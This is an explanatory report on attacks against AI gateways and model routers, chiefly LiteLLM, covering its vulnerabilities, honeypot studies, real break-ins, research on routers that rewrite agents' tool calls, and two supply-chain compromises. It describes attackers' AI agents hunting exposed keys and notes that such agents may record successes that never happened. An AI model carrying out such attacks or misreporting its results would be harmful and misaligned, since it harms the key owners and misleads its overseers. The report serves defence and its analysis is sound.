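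The flaw CVE-2026-42208 gave anyone who could reach the LiteLLM gateway over the network access to its database. When LiteLLM checked a caller's key, it inserted whatever the caller had sent into a database query, so an attacker could send part of a query instead of a key. The database contained users' virtual keys, the provider keys and some of the gateway's own settings. *U.S. CISA adds a flaw in BerriAI LiteLLM* (Paganini, 2026) reports that BerriAI, the company behind LiteLLM, fixed the flaw in version 1.83.7 on 19 April.

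Clark (2026), of the security company Sysdig, reports in *CVE-2026-42208* that an attacker exploited this flaw within 36 hours of its entry on 24 April into the global GitHub database that automatic warning tools read. News reports described this as 36 hours from disclosure, but BerriAI had published its own notice on 20 April, so companies that followed the project closely had more than five days. The attacker went straight to the three tables that hold secrets and ignored the lists of users and teams, which suggests that someone had studied LiteLLM's database layout beforehand. Clark saw no attempt to use a stolen key afterwards.

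A copy of the provider-key table alone might not have given the attacker usable keys. LiteLLM encrypts the provider keys in its database, and the key for decrypting them is on the server, according to Obsidian Security's *Breaking LiteLLM*. But the attacker had also tried to read the gateway's settings, which often include the master key, the credential with full administrative powers. Clark advised companies to replace every key on any vulnerable gateway exposed to the internet, even without evidence of theft. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, added the flaw to its catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities and gave federal agencies until 11 May to deal with it.

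CVE-2026-42271 let an attacker run commands on a LiteLLM gateway's server. LiteLLM lets users test the connection to an agent's tool before saving it, and the test ran whatever command the caller supplied. Any valid gateway key was enough, including one issued to a developer only for sending prompts. Version 1.83.7 restricted the test to administrators. Then, in early June, the security company Horizon3.ai showed that a second flaw, in the web framework Starlette that LiteLLM uses, removed the need for a key on servers where neither flaw had been fixed. An attacker could reach the provider keys and other secrets stored on the gateway, as well as the systems connected to it, according to Help Net Security's *LiteLLM vulnerability under active attack, CISA warns (CVE-2026-42271)*.

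CISA listed this flaw as exploited on 8 June and set a deadline of 22 June. The Hacker News noted at the time that there was no public information about who the attackers were, whom they had attacked or whether they had succeeded.

Obsidian Security found a way for an ordinary user to become an administrator. LiteLLM let users create keys for themselves and restrict each key to certain functions, but it did not check that the user was entitled to those functions, so a user could create a key with more access than they were allowed. LiteLLM also let users change the role in their own record. Administrators could install checks written as program code, and the barrier meant to confine that code failed. A junior developer, or someone who stole that developer's key, could therefore take over the whole server. This would expose the master key, every provider key, the credentials for connected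 tools and all the conversations passing through, and let the intruder alter the model's replies.

Obsidian reported the problems on 19 February. BerriAI merged a first repair five days later but did not release the full set of fixes until version 1.83.14 on 25 April, partly because several functions that create or change keys lacked the same check. Even in later versions, an administrator can run commands on the server, because some agent tools start as programs there. Obsidian considers this a trade-off and advises companies to give the administrator role only to people they would trust with the machine itself.

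*Off Guard* (Shriki, 2026) described two more flaws that the security company Wiz had found with the help of Claude Code. CVE-2026-59822 let callers without a valid key use the tools connected to a gateway. CVE-2026-59821 let someone who already had administrative access run code with full control of the host, from which an intruder might steal the gateway operator's cloud credentials. On 14 October, *Security flaws found in top open source AI gateway* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported a later set of flaws that could affect millions of users, and said they should patch immediately.

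| Flaw | What an attacker needed | What it exposed | Fixed in |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-42208 | Network access to the gateway | Gateway keys, provider keys and settings in the database | 1.83.7 (19 April) |
| CVE-2026-42271 | Any gateway key, or none if Starlette was also out of date | The whole server | 1.83.7 (19 April) |
| Obsidian Security's three flaws | An ordinary user's key | The whole server and its traffic | 1.83.14 (25 April) |
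| CVE-2026-59822 | Network access to the gateway | Connected tools | 1.84.0 |

Programmers have known for decades not to build database queries out of text from strangers, and to check permissions at every step. These mistakes matter more in a gateway because it holds a company's keys. A missing permission check in LiteLLM exposed every model account the company had, while the same mistake in a program for booking meeting rooms would expose the bookings.

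Patching quickly would have helped a lot. A company that installed version 1.83.7 within a week of its release had closed the database flaw before the first attack that Clark recorded. But LiteLLM's code and fixes are public. BerriAI merged a fix for the key permissions on 9 April, 16 days before the release that completed it, and anyone who read the change could work out its purpose. Attackers often start from such changes before a flaw has a catalogue number, according to Wiz's *Inside 90 days of attacks on AI infrastructure*.

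### What decoy servers recorded

Much of the evidence about attacks on gateways comes from honeypots, decoy servers that look badly protected and record everything visitors do. No employee or customer has any reason to contact them, so almost all the visitors are scanning or attacking. Some honeypots also contain canary tokens, fake secrets that alert their owner when somebody tries to use them.

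A server on the public internet will probably be found within hours, but most of the traffic counted in headline attack figures is reconnaissance. *What we learned running an LLM Honeypot network* (Lenhard, 2026) describes 14 decoys that Vectoral, a fraud-detection company, set up in late October to imitate LiteLLM and two programs for running models. The first malicious request arrived within five hours, and in four weeks the decoys received 426,832 requests from 11,312 internet addresses. About three quarters of the requests just gathered information about the server, for example by asking which models it offered, and only about 6% of the addresses ever asked a model to write anything.

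Wiz ran decoys of LiteLLM and other AI software for 90 days and reported in late summer on what attackers did once inside. Attackers used both CVE-2026-59822 and CVE-2026-42271 against the LiteLLM decoys. Through CVE-2026-42271, they installed a program that used the host's processor and electricity to mine cryptocurrency. They made the connection test appear successful and deleted the files that had installed the miner, leaving little on the disk for an investigator to find.

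Some intruders clearly knew LiteLLM well. They searched the running program's memory for the master key, because it was not in any file on the disk. On decoys that still had the default master key, they asked the model to name itself, which told them which provider's service they could use or steal. CVE-2026-59822 was not fixed until version 1.84.0 (eSecurity Planet, *Wiz Finds Active LiteLLM and MCP Attacks Targeting AI Infrastructure*, 2026), so the April updates alone did not stop everything Wiz recorded.

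Canary tokens can show that an attacker has used a stolen secret, which ordinary logs cannot. ai.rud.is (2026) described a visitor who took a planted cloud credential on 3 September and tried it ten seconds later on Bedrock, Amazon's service for using AI models. The visitor chose the smallest and cheapest model in Amazon's Nova family, which is better suited to checking that a credential works or making as many calls as possible than to getting good answers. A visit from another continent on another day had shown the same ten-second gap, so the theft was almost certainly automated.

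CJ Moses, Amazon's chief information security officer, reported that between 3 October and 5 November 2026 some of the company's decoys posed as servers offering AI models, and attackers' AI agents sent requests to them. According to Digital Matters' *AI Agents Are Hunting Exposed AI Gateways for API Keys* (2026), the agents were using the decoys as their model servers, so their requests contained their instructions, the results of their tools and their notes on what they had found. Amazon could read all of this because it ran the servers, just as any gateway operator can read the prompts sent through its gateway.

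The notes described work against hundreds of targets. In one campaign, the agents searched the internet for AI applications that contained provider keys, tested the keys and put the working ones in a shared pool. The search then ran on models accessed with these stolen keys, which lowered the cost of stealing more.

The agents also graded what they found. A lead was level 1, a working key was level 2, and a find with a measurable return, such as readable data or a balance to spend, was level 3. They treated keys that had been public for more than 30 days as low-value, presumably because many owners would have revoked them by then. This largely fits what Florêncio and Herley would predict, and it suggests that replacing keys quickly makes them less attractive to steal.

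Amazon named 12 target programs. Five were gateways or tools for reselling access, including LiteLLM and One API. The other seven included Dify, which people use to build AI applications, and the chat program Open WebUI, so choosing something other than LiteLLM gave little protection. Most of the methods needed no newly discovered flaw. The agents looked for default passwords, administration pages without a login, unfinished installations, and keys left in web page code. They also used known flaws in Langflow and RAGFlow, for which fixes existed, and a way around the login in the One API family, for which Digital Matters named no fix.

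These notes concerned other people's servers, so they provide more information about real targets than a decoy's log normally does. But an AI agent can record a success that never happened. The Hacker News' *Amazon Uncovers AI Agent Campaign Targeting LiteLLM, Dify, and Other Apps* (2026) reported that Amazon could not verify the results in the notes and had only moderate confidence that the agents ran on ARTEX.

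In December, Amazon described an AI agent that attacked a decoy tool server. Faisal (2026) wrote in *AWS Caught an AI Agent Running a 94-Step Hack in 12.7 Minutes* that the agent tested the decoy's fake cloud credentials within ten seconds and took 94 actions in under 13 minutes. At that speed, staff who read alerts once an hour would learn of the break-in after it was over.

None of these studies can show how many real gateways attackers have breached. Decoys are deliberately easy to find and enter, and this scanning doesn't reach gateways on a company's internal network. Decoys also miss employees who misuse valid keys and skilled intruders who want one particular company's data and have no reason to visit random servers. Most of the firms that publish these figures sell security products, which gives them a reason to emphasize the largest number.

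### Break-ins at real organisations

Microsoft (2026) describes a break-in at a real LiteLLM gateway. The intruder probably entered through the gateway's exposed interface, and the evidence was consistent with an attack combining CVE-2026-42271 and the Starlette flaw. The intruder copied provider keys, the master key and the database password from the running program's settings, then used the password to copy the tables of models and gateway keys. They also installed a cryptocurrency miner, removed any miners left by rival attackers, and added a login key so they could return later.

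Clark and Wiz saw attackers try to steal keys from decoys, and this case shows that keys have been stolen from real systems too. Microsoft did not report what the thief did with the stolen keys.

In another of Microsoft's cases, the intruder altered a server running RAGFlow, software that companies use to search their documents with AI. From then on, the server sent out a copy of every provider key entered into it. Replacing the keys, the usual advice after a breach, works in such a case only if the company cleans or rebuilds the server before entering the new ones. Otherwise, the thief receives those too.

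Darktrace, a British security company, found a third kind of victim on 12 June, when it noticed a cloud server named "LiteLLM-Proxy" contacting cryptocurrency-mining services. The server had permission to use models on Bedrock, but SiliconANGLE's *Darktrace finds AI gateway with Amazon Bedrock access hijacked for cryptomining* (2026) called the abuse ordinary. Expert Insights' *Amazon Bedrock AI Gateway Compromised By Cryptomining Malware* (2026) described the server as exposed and reported that it had downloaded XMRig, a common mining program, before the contacts began. An intruder who wants processing power can use a gateway like any other server, so the value of what it holds does not explain the attack. But such an intruder is then on the same machine as the company's model access and may decide to use or sell it.

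Shriki scanned roughly 3,000 LiteLLM servers that were reachable from the internet and found that 9.6% accepted the default master key or required no credential at all. That is close to 300 servers, though some may have been decoys that other researchers had set up to imitate this mistake. The scan did not establish how many of the servers had been broken into.

A gateway in that condition has no realistic chance of staying below the 2% limit in the worked example, because strangers find new servers within hours and routinely try the default key. Its owner would probably have been safer with 20 scattered stores. A gateway that only the company's own network can reach, and that its staff patch within days, might well stay below the limit. But scans of the public internet cannot find such gateways, so they provide no breach rate to compare with the limit.

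## When the intermediary changes the reply

Most of the intruders described so far wanted keys or computing power, but someone who controls a gateway can also change the replies that pass through it. A person who reads an altered reply in a chat window gets a wrong answer, while an agent may receive a different command and run it.

### Why the agent cannot tell

Encrypting the connections on either side of a gateway doesn't prove what the model wrote. As Xie and colleagues point out, the agent can't tell the provider's exact reply from a substitute. A developer who sets a gateway's address agrees to let the gateway read the traffic, and in practice also lets it rewrite the traffic.

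Suppose the developer asks the agent to fix the failing build, and the model replies with a command to install a common software package. If the gateway swaps in an attacker's package, the agent installs it. The tool call is still correctly formatted, and the explanation beside it still describes a sensible step.

The usual protections act before the reply reaches the gateway, so they can't catch changes made there. A prompt filter checks what goes into the model, and safety training affects what the model writes. Many gateways can also check replies, but an intruder who controls the gateway controls that check too.

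*Rewriting the Response Path* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested five leading models on Agent Security Bench, a set of tasks for agents in ten roles. Instructions hidden in the prompt made the agents take the attacker's action on 42.6% of tasks, while changes to the model's reply did so on 89.1%. The researchers caution that the two rates aren't directly comparable, because an attacker who changes the reply doesn't have to persuade the model of anything. But the results show that a model's resistance to malicious prompts offers no protection against changes to its reply.

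In another experiment, a router inserted security holes into bug fixes for Django, a popular framework for building websites. Tampering raised the share of fixes that failed a hidden security test from 10.5% to 69%, while the share that passed the ordinary tests fell only from about 60% to 52%. The experiment was small, with one run for each of five models on 12 bugs. On a larger set of programming exercises, 99.7% of the tampered solutions that passed the ordinary tests contained the weakened code. In one case, a single changed line reopened a well-known kind of security hole in a web page, and Claude Code reported that it had verified the fix.

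Filters that looked for suspicious code did badly because the altered code was valid and plausible. The best one caught 30% of the changes in the exercises and 9% in Django, at a setting that allowed 5% false alarms. But the tampering roughly doubled token use on the affected turns, because the router made an extra call to the model so that the wording would match the change. A company that checks its token use turn by turn might notice.

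*Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (Fu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of 400 prepared alterations to replies on four coding agents: Claude Code, Cursor, OpenCode and OpenAI's Codex. Some alterations replaced the whole reply with a single command, while others rewrote the explanation to fit the new action. Without extra protection, none of the agents blocked any of the alterations. Lists of permitted commands helped somewhat, as did having a second model review each reply, but neither fully solved the problem.

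In both studies, the researchers ran the router themselves, so their results show what a dishonest operator could do, but not how many operators do it.

### What 428 routers did

In *Your Agent Is Mine*, Liu, Shou and colleagues (2026) looked for this behaviour in the market for cheap model access. They bought access to 28 routers from the Chinese marketplaces Taobao and Xianyu and from Shopify-hosted shops, and collected 400 free ones from public communities. People use such routers to save money, reach several providers with one key, or get access where buying directly from a provider is difficult.

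*Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet* (Crosley, 2026) describes the full paper's method. The researchers opened an account with each router and used it to run a coding agent on an isolated test machine. They gave the agent programming tasks, carried out every tool call that came back, and watched for unexpected network connections, file changes and running programs. They counted a router as injecting malicious code only if it turned a tool call into a command or package that an attacker controlled. They also sent canary tokens through the routers, using credentials for AWS, Amazon's cloud service, and the private key to an Ethereum cryptocurrency wallet containing a little money.

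| What the router did | Paid routers (28) | Free routers (400) |
|---|---|---|
| Injected malicious code into tool calls | 1 | 8 |
| Did so only under chosen conditions (included in the row above) | 0 | 2 |
| Used a planted AWS credential | 0 | 17 |
| Emptied the planted cryptocurrency wallet | 0 | 1 |

About 2% of the routers injected malicious code. One of the 28 paid routers did so, but that sample is too small to show whether paying makes a customer safer. Even if the 28 were a random sample, the true rate among paid routers could be anywhere from about 0.1% to 18%. The wallet held less than $50, so at least one operator was willing to steal very small sums.

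Of the two routers that hid their behaviour, one began altering replies only after 50 requests. The other altered them only when the agent seemed to be running without human approval on a project written in Rust or Go. A customer who tested the first router with ten requests, or used the second for a Python project, would have found nothing wrong. Other routers may have altered replies only under conditions that the tests never met, so the count of nine is a minimum.

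The theft figures are also minimums, because the researchers could detect a theft only when someone used what had been stolen. They could not detect a router saving prompts if nobody used the saved copies.

A request may also pass through several routers before it reaches the provider, as when a reseller buys access from an aggregator that buys it from another service. According to Help Net Security's *Command integrity breaks in the LLM routing layer*, each router in such a chain can read and change the traffic, and the others can't detect the change. The customer chooses only the first router. Some routers in the table may therefore have passed on someone else's changes without their operators knowing.

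### How strangers' traffic reached two sets of decoys

Liu and colleagues then ran two decoy studies to see how an apparently honest router could expose its customers. In one, they leaked one of their own OpenAI keys on Chinese forums and in WeChat and Telegram groups that router operators used. Other people used 100 million tokens on it, and the traffic exposed more than seven Codex sessions. The researchers couldn't always tell whether the key had been used by a router operator, an unrelated person, or someone further along a chain of routers. But if an operator uses a leaked key to save money, whoever owns the account may be able to see the prompts of the operator's customers.

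In the other study, the researchers set up poorly protected routers as decoys on 20 web domains and 20 internet addresses. Crosley reports that the decoys drew more than 40,000 unauthorised access attempts from 147 addresses. Other people then began routing requests to AI models through the decoys, which handled about 2 billion billed tokens and exposed 99 credentials across 440 Codex sessions from 398 projects or machines. The researchers kept only summary data and scrambled identifiers.

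In 401 of the 440 sessions, or 91%, the agent ran commands without asking a person. A malicious owner of the decoys could have run undisguised commands on those developers' machines. The 91% may not apply to developers in general, since all these sessions came through improvised routes, and people who accept such a route may also be more relaxed about approvals. But the developers probably didn't know their traffic was passing through servers set up as bait.

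### Three defences on the developer's side

Liu and colleagues also built a malicious router and tested it with the agents Claude Code, Codex, OpenCode and OpenClaw. None of the four checked where a tool call came from. The calls it altered almost always reached the agent in a valid format, though a permission prompt or a restricted environment could still have stopped the agent from carrying them out.

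The researchers then tested three defences that a developer can install without help from the provider.

| Defence | Altered commands | Substituted packages | Changes made only under chosen conditions | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy gate | 100% blocked | 100% blocked | Not measured | 1.0% |
| Anomaly screening | 89.0% flagged | 50.0% flagged | 50.9% flagged | 6.7% |
| Log that nobody can edit afterwards | Recorded only | Recorded only | Recorded only | None |

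The policy gate blocks any command that downloads from a site or installs a package not on an approved list. It stopped all 1,000 malicious samples and wrongly blocked ten of 1,000 harmless commands. When the researchers adapted their samples to the gate, every one got past it, but they still considered it the strongest of the three defences. They detected no hidden conditions in most of the malicious routers they found on the market, so a defence against crude attacks would probably be useful there.

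The gate needs careful setup. Crosley points out that the paper describes two versions of it, one of which has no list of approved packages. That version would let through a malicious package from the usual download site. Crosley also warns that Claude Code doesn't treat it as a refusal if the gate program crashes or takes too long, so the command runs when nobody is approving commands.

Anomaly screening scores each tool call for features that often appear in attacks. An agent that makes 1,000 harmless tool calls a day would set off about 67 false alarms at the tested setting, and people would soon stop reading them. With false alarms limited to 1%, the screening caught only 43.5% of the altered commands and almost none of the substituted packages.

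After an incident, investigators can use the log to identify which sessions and credentials passed through a suspect router, though the log can't prevent an attack. Each entry takes up about 1.26 kilobytes, so even a busy team can keep one. However, the log contains only the version of the reply that arrived. To prove that a router changed it, an investigator would also need the provider's copy of the original, which doesn't exist if the provider keeps no content.

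All these figures come from samples the researchers generated themselves, so the defences may perform differently in real use. All three check whether a tool call looks dangerous, but none can establish that the model wrote it. The altered Django fixes contained no suspicious download or package, so nothing in them would have triggered a policy gate.

### From cheap routers to company gateways

The 2% rate is not an estimate for company-run gateways, because Liu and colleagues left out enterprise and invitation-only services and found most of their routers in Chinese-language marketplaces and communities. Someone who gives strangers free access to expensive models has to cover the cost, and stealing from those users is one way to do it. The staff who run a company's own gateway don't have that motive.

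Operators of hosted routers may have a financial reason to make subtler changes. *Evidence-Bound Gateway-Path Provenance for Third-Party LLM Inference* (2026) warns that a gateway can use a cheaper model than the customer asked for, hide that it switched models after a failure, or report usage that never happened, all while returning a normal-looking reply. A large router with a reputation to protect has more to lose from this than an anonymous seller, but customers can't easily check what either one does.

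The weakness doesn't depend on who runs the gateway. Luo and colleagues write that it exists wherever an agent accepts tool calls from an intermediary, including an enterprise gateway, without proof of their origin. Someone with administrator access to a company's gateway can misuse its ordinary functions to change replies. The Hacker News (2026) reported a demonstration in which a compromised LiteLLM server sent Claude Code a forged tool call.

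Tampering at a company's gateway could do much more damage than tampering at a free router used by one person. An intruder who controls a gateway serving 200 developers can alter the code that all of them write, and some of that code will end up in products the company sells. Replacing the keys afterwards would not remove the altered code, so the company would have to review everything its agents had written or installed while the intruder was there.

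### Signed replies

A provider could solve much of this problem by signing its replies. It would compute a signature from the reply and a private key that only it holds. The agent would check the signature with the provider's public key before acting, and the check would fail if anyone had changed the reply on the way. Email services already use a similar system, DKIM, to show that a message came from the domain it names. Liu and colleagues propose that the signature cover the model's name, the tool call and a one-time number chosen by the agent. The number would prevent anyone from passing off an old reply as a new one.

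Luo and colleagues built a working version. Honest gateways often rearrange a reply's formatting, so signing every character would make agents reject genuine replies. They therefore signed only the parts that determine what the agent does, after putting them into a standard form. In their tests, the system rejected every altered reply and none of the 694 genuine ones. It added about three milliseconds to requests that typically took nearly 18 seconds.

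The tests didn't cover replies that a gateway reassembles from streamed pieces, although coding agents usually receive replies as streams. The system also leaves ordinary prose unsigned, so a gateway could still change an answer meant for a person. And the agent has to get the provider's public key through a channel the gateway can't tamper with.

A company could still use its gateway to read and record signed traffic and to refuse tool calls, but it could no longer rewrite a tool call without the agent noticing. Because the system also signs requests, a gateway that masks personal data in prompts would probably fail the check unless the provider made an exception.

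No major provider appears to sign its tool calls yet. Liu and colleagues knew of none in April 2026, and found no such mechanism in the MCP specification. *AIRP Provenance Seal and Register* (Flores, 2026), a draft proposal for an internet standard, still described model replies as "unattributed text" in August. In *Feature Request*, a user on OpenAI's forum has asked OpenAI and Anthropic for signatures. One small service, EigenAI, signs every reply. The signature covers the model's name, the prompt and the output, according to EigenLabs' *Verify Signature*.

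Anthropic's FlashProve, a prototype announced in November, addresses the related problem of proving which model produced a reply. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic presents FlashProve to verify AI models*, it needs up to 95 times as much GPU processing. An ordinary signature takes far less computation because it proves only that the provider sent the reply, which is enough to detect whether a gateway changed it.

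Since signing adds so little overhead, the obstacle may be commercial. The blogger meawoppl (2026) argues that a signature makes an answer more valuable to pass around, while the provider is still paid only once. This may be true of a signed legal summary, but hardly anyone would resell a command to run one developer's tests. More likely, providers have had little reason to add signatures because customers who connect directly gain little from them. *Toward Trustworthy LLM Router Ecosystems* argues that a workable defence must suit the incentives of users, routers and providers, and proposes introducing protections in stages that each bring an immediate benefit. Attested routers, which run in protected hardware, can work without the provider's cooperation.

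Customers can also test a router from outside by comparing its replies and bills with what they expect. *What the Middleman Delivers* (2026) did this using public interfaces and account records. Its checks could reveal discrepancies but could not prove which model had answered or what route the reply had taken.

Having the provider sign its replies would not have stopped the 17 routers that used planted AWS credentials, because those routers could read the credentials in the requests.

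## Reaching a gateway through its suppliers: the LiteLLM compromise of March 2026

Installing an update can let an attacker into a company's gateway, even if the company keeps the gateway off the public internet and patches it promptly. This is a supply-chain compromise, in which an attacker reaches victims through a trusted supplier's software or service. On 24 March 2026, two malicious versions of LiteLLM appeared on the Python Package Index (PyPI), the public site from which programmers download most Python software. The attackers had obtained LiteLLM's publishing credential by tampering with a security scanner that LiteLLM used to check its code.

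### From a security scanner to LiteLLM

Trivy, a free program from Aqua Security, searches software for known flaws. Many projects run it in their build system, the servers that automatically test each change to a program and package new versions for release. A build system often holds the credentials for publishing those versions, and any program that runs there may be able to read them.

On 19 March, a group called TeamPCP took over Trivy's releases. SiliconANGLE (2026), citing the security company Forcepoint, reported that the group posed as Trivy's maintainers to submit changes and then triggered the project's automatic release process. According to BoostSecurity's *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM* (2026), the group used an automation account to publish a malicious version of Trivy and to change 75 of the 76 version labels on a companion tool that runs Trivy in GitHub's build service. A label's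 owner can point it to different code, so projects that used one of the changed labels to get an older version received the attackers' code too.

The group attacked a second scanner, Checkmarx's KICS, on 23 March, and then moved on to LiteLLM. LiteLLM's build script always installed the latest version of Trivy, as JFrog's *Popular litellm Python package is the latest victim* explains, so it picked up the malicious scanner without anyone at LiteLLM choosing to update. The scanner then copied LiteLLM's PyPI token, a secret string that lets its holder publish packages under LiteLLM's name. Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* places this theft in GitHub's build service, while BoostSecurity traces it to a different service, CircleCI, though the theft would have worked in much the same way on either.

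The attackers used the token to publish LiteLLM 1.82.7 at 10:39 UTC on 24 March and 1.82.8 thirteen minutes later, according to Integrity360's *When Security Scanners Become the Weapon* (2026).

### Clean source code, malicious package

LiteLLM's source code is public on GitHub, but most users install a ready-made package from PyPI. The build system normally makes this package from the source, but PyPI doesn't check that the two match. It accepts any correctly formed package uploaded with a valid token. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) reports that the attackers appear to have skipped the build system and uploaded their packages directly. The company found no malicious code in the main copy of the source, so a customer could have reviewed that code on GitHub, found nothing wrong, and still installed the malware.

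In version 1.82.7, the attackers hid their code in the file that runs the gateway server, so it ran only when a program loaded that file. Version 1.82.8 also included a startup file, which Python runs whenever any Python program starts, even one that doesn't use LiteLLM. The malware looked for cloud credentials, database passwords, keys to other servers, and secrets in the computer's settings. It encrypted what it found and sent it to the attackers' web address, which resembled one of LiteLLM's.

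The startup file exposed the attack because each Python process that ran it launched another, until the computer ran out of memory. This happened to Callum McMahon of FutureSearch while he was testing a plugin for the code editor Cursor. *Anatomy of a Supply Chain Attack* (2026) describes how the plugin installed LiteLLM automatically, and how McMahon traced the crash to the new package, decoded the hidden program and published a warning. FutureSearch's team used Claude Code to help find the cause.

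Integrity360 puts the discovery at 11:48 UTC. About an hour later, the attackers flooded the warning thread on GitHub with spam and used a maintainer's hijacked account to close it.

Trend Micro's *Your AI Stack Just Handed Over Your Root Keys* argues that better-written malware would have gone unnoticed and that "we got lucky". This may be an overstatement, since researchers also scan new packages for malware. But version 1.82.7 had no startup file, so it could not have crashed McMahon's computer in this way. If the attackers had stopped at that version, they would probably have had more time before being detected.

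### How long, and how many downloads

LiteLLM's notice states that the packages were available for about 40 minutes, and many later reports repeat this figure. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) states that 2 hours and 32 minutes passed between the upload and the quarantine, when PyPI blocked downloads of the packages.

PyPI's figure of about two and a half hours is almost certainly right. A 40-minute window would have ended at 11:19, half an hour before McMahon found the malware. PyPI also counted more than 119,000 downloads of the two versions. Over 40 minutes, that would be nearly 3,000 a minute, but LiteLLM's normal rate for all versions together was about 1,700. Over two and a half hours, the rate is about 780 a minute, a little under half the normal rate. From this, PyPI estimated that 40–50% of LiteLLM installations took whatever version was newest.

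Some accounts give a window of more than five hours. LiteLLM advised people to check anything they had installed between 10:39 and 16:00 UTC. Dholakia and Jaff (2026) explain in *Security Townhall Updates* that the team and PyPI had deleted the packages by 16:00. The quarantine had come almost three hours earlier.

Download counts also vary. InfoQ's *PyPI Supply Chain Attack Compromises LiteLLM, Enabling the Exfiltration of Sensitive Information* (2026) reported over 40,000 downloads of "a compromised version", so the figure may cover only one of the two. PyPI's total comes from the service that delivered the files, but it is not a count of victims, because a build system may download the same package many times a day.

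### How many organisations

In August, the security company CloudSEK (2026) announced that the attack might have affected more than 2,500 organisations and 434,000 pipelines, automated sequences of steps that build and test software. SC Media's headline, *LiteLLM supply chain attack impacted over 2,500 organizations* (2026), stated the number of organisations as fact, but the article said that the figures needed independent verification and that Nvidia, AWS, Samsung and Salesforce were only potentially affected.

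In a statement quoted by CPO Magazine, CloudSEK called its numbers "reconstructed exposure" and said they did not prove that every organisation on its list had been compromised or every credential stolen. Its pipeline figure is more than three times PyPI's count of downloads, so most of those pipelines can't have downloaded the malware from PyPI themselves, though some could have reused a stored copy.

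Even so, CloudSEK and another security company, Hudson Rock, advised any company that knows it ran one of the two versions to assume that it had been compromised. Leaving a stolen key in use can do far more harm than spending some time replacing keys that nobody stole.

The Australian Federal Police gave a lower number of organisations for a much wider set of attacks. They estimated that TeamPCP's whole campaign, which hit LiteLLM, Trivy and several other projects, compromised more than 1,000 organisations and exposed over 500,000 credentials. Martin (2026), in *Australia charges two men for TeamPCP supply-chain hacking spree*, names the European Commission and GitHub among the campaign's victims, but this doesn't establish that the attackers reached either through LiteLLM. Neither the police estimate nor CloudSEK's list shows how many organisations lost data because of the two LiteLLM packages.

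Police arrested two men, aged 21 and 23, in Western Australia on 26 August. The men face 14 charges between them. Police allege that both were "principal participants" in TeamPCP and were paid in cryptocurrency. A court has yet to rule on the allegations. *Australian police arrest two men accused of widespread open-source software hacking* (Vicens, 2026) reports that the investigation began in April with information from security companies, and that the group's attacks led to the extortion of some businesses. In a LinkedIn post quoted in the article, the Google analyst Austin Larsen described TeamPCP as a community of skilled peers rather than a unified group, so two arrests may not end its activity.

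### What depended on LiteLLM being a gateway

Most of the harm in March could have come from any popular Python package. Three days after the LiteLLM attack, TeamPCP put credential-stealing code into Telnyx, a package for building telephone services. Datadog Security Labs advised users of both packages to treat every credential on the affected machine as exposed. There is also little sign that the attackers chose LiteLLM for the keys it holds. According to SC Media, CloudSEK says the attackers reached LiteLLM indirectly, because its build system had installed the malicious scanner.

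The malware could find the whole company's keys on a gateway server, whereas on a developer's laptop it might find only one person's. Sonatype's *Compromised litellm PyPI Package Delivers Multi-Stage Credential Stealer* cites LiteLLM's position and popularity as reasons for attackers to target it.

But LiteLLM is also a library that other programs include, as McMahon's plugin did, and many of the people who installed it weren't running a gateway. Companies that ran the gateway from LiteLLM's official Docker image, a ready-to-run bundle of a program and everything it needs, escaped the March attack. LiteLLM built the image with fixed versions of its packages and did not use the malicious ones from PyPI.

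### The second compromise, in October

On 21 October, attackers released another malicious version, 1.107.0, and this time the official images also contained the malware. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *LiteLLM 1.107.0 war ein Credential-Stealer* that for over two and a half hours, anyone who requested the latest image received a malicious one. According to the security company SafeDep, whose analysis Cornelißen describes, the malware copied provider keys from the gateway's own database. This danger is specific to gateways, and the March attack had largely spared those running the official images.

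Wiz counted about 49,000 downloads. Martin (2026) reports in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* that, within about four and a half hours of the upload, someone was using stolen Amazon credentials to see which AI models those credentials gave access to. By 26 October, no affected organisation had publicly confirmed a breach.

Jensen and Wang (2026), in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release*, trace the attack to May, when someone at LiteLLM mistakenly published a settings file containing the master key for an internal tool that ran coding agents. The company removed the file and listed the key for revocation, but never revoked it. On 10 October, an intruder used the key to enter the tool and found a GitHub token belonging to the owner of the company's GitHub organisation. The token gave the intruder control of all the company's repositories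 there and let them bypass the extra sign-in check that GitHub normally requires for sensitive changes.

The intruder also stole tokens from two engineers. The intruder then pointed the release system at their own repository, started the release as one engineer, and approved it as the other. LiteLLM normally required approval from a special account tied to a device in its office, but it had relaxed this rule a few days earlier to release fixes more often. Jensen and Wang note that the owner's token would have allowed the intruder to remove the rule anyway.

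As a result, LiteLLM's own release system built, signed and published the malware, despite the changes the company had made after March to secure it. The attacker remains unidentified.

### Which safeguards would have broken the chain

| Safeguard | March | October |
|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM installs a fixed version of Trivy | Would have kept out the malicious scanner | Irrelevant, as Trivy played no part |
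| LiteLLM uses short-lived publishing credentials | Would have left no lasting token to steal | Could not stop an attacker who controlled the release system |
| Someone compares each package with the public source | Would have revealed the added code | Probably the same, because the code came from another repository |
| Customers install a fixed version of LiteLLM | Would have kept them on a clean version | The same |
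| Customers wait three days before installing a new package | Would have outlasted the attack | The same for packages from PyPI |

A fixed version protects best when it refers to the exact contents of the software. TeamPCP moved Trivy's version labels, so a project that relied on a label could still receive malicious code. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file's contents, so it changes if anyone alters the file. PyPI recommends that programmers keep a lock file, which lists the exact version and hash of every package a program needs. Fixing the version number alone would have protected LiteLLM's own customers in March, because the attackers added new versions and left the old ones unchanged.

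LiteLLM's stolen PyPI token was long-lived, so a thief could use it from any computer until somebody revoked it. PyPI also offers Trusted Publishers, which lets a project's release system request a new, short-lived token for each release. LiteLLM and Telnyx adopted it after the attacks. Malware inside the release process could still use such a token before it expires, which is a good reason to keep scanners out of the part of the build system that publishes. After March, LiteLLM moved to a new build system that separates scanning and publishing more strictly.

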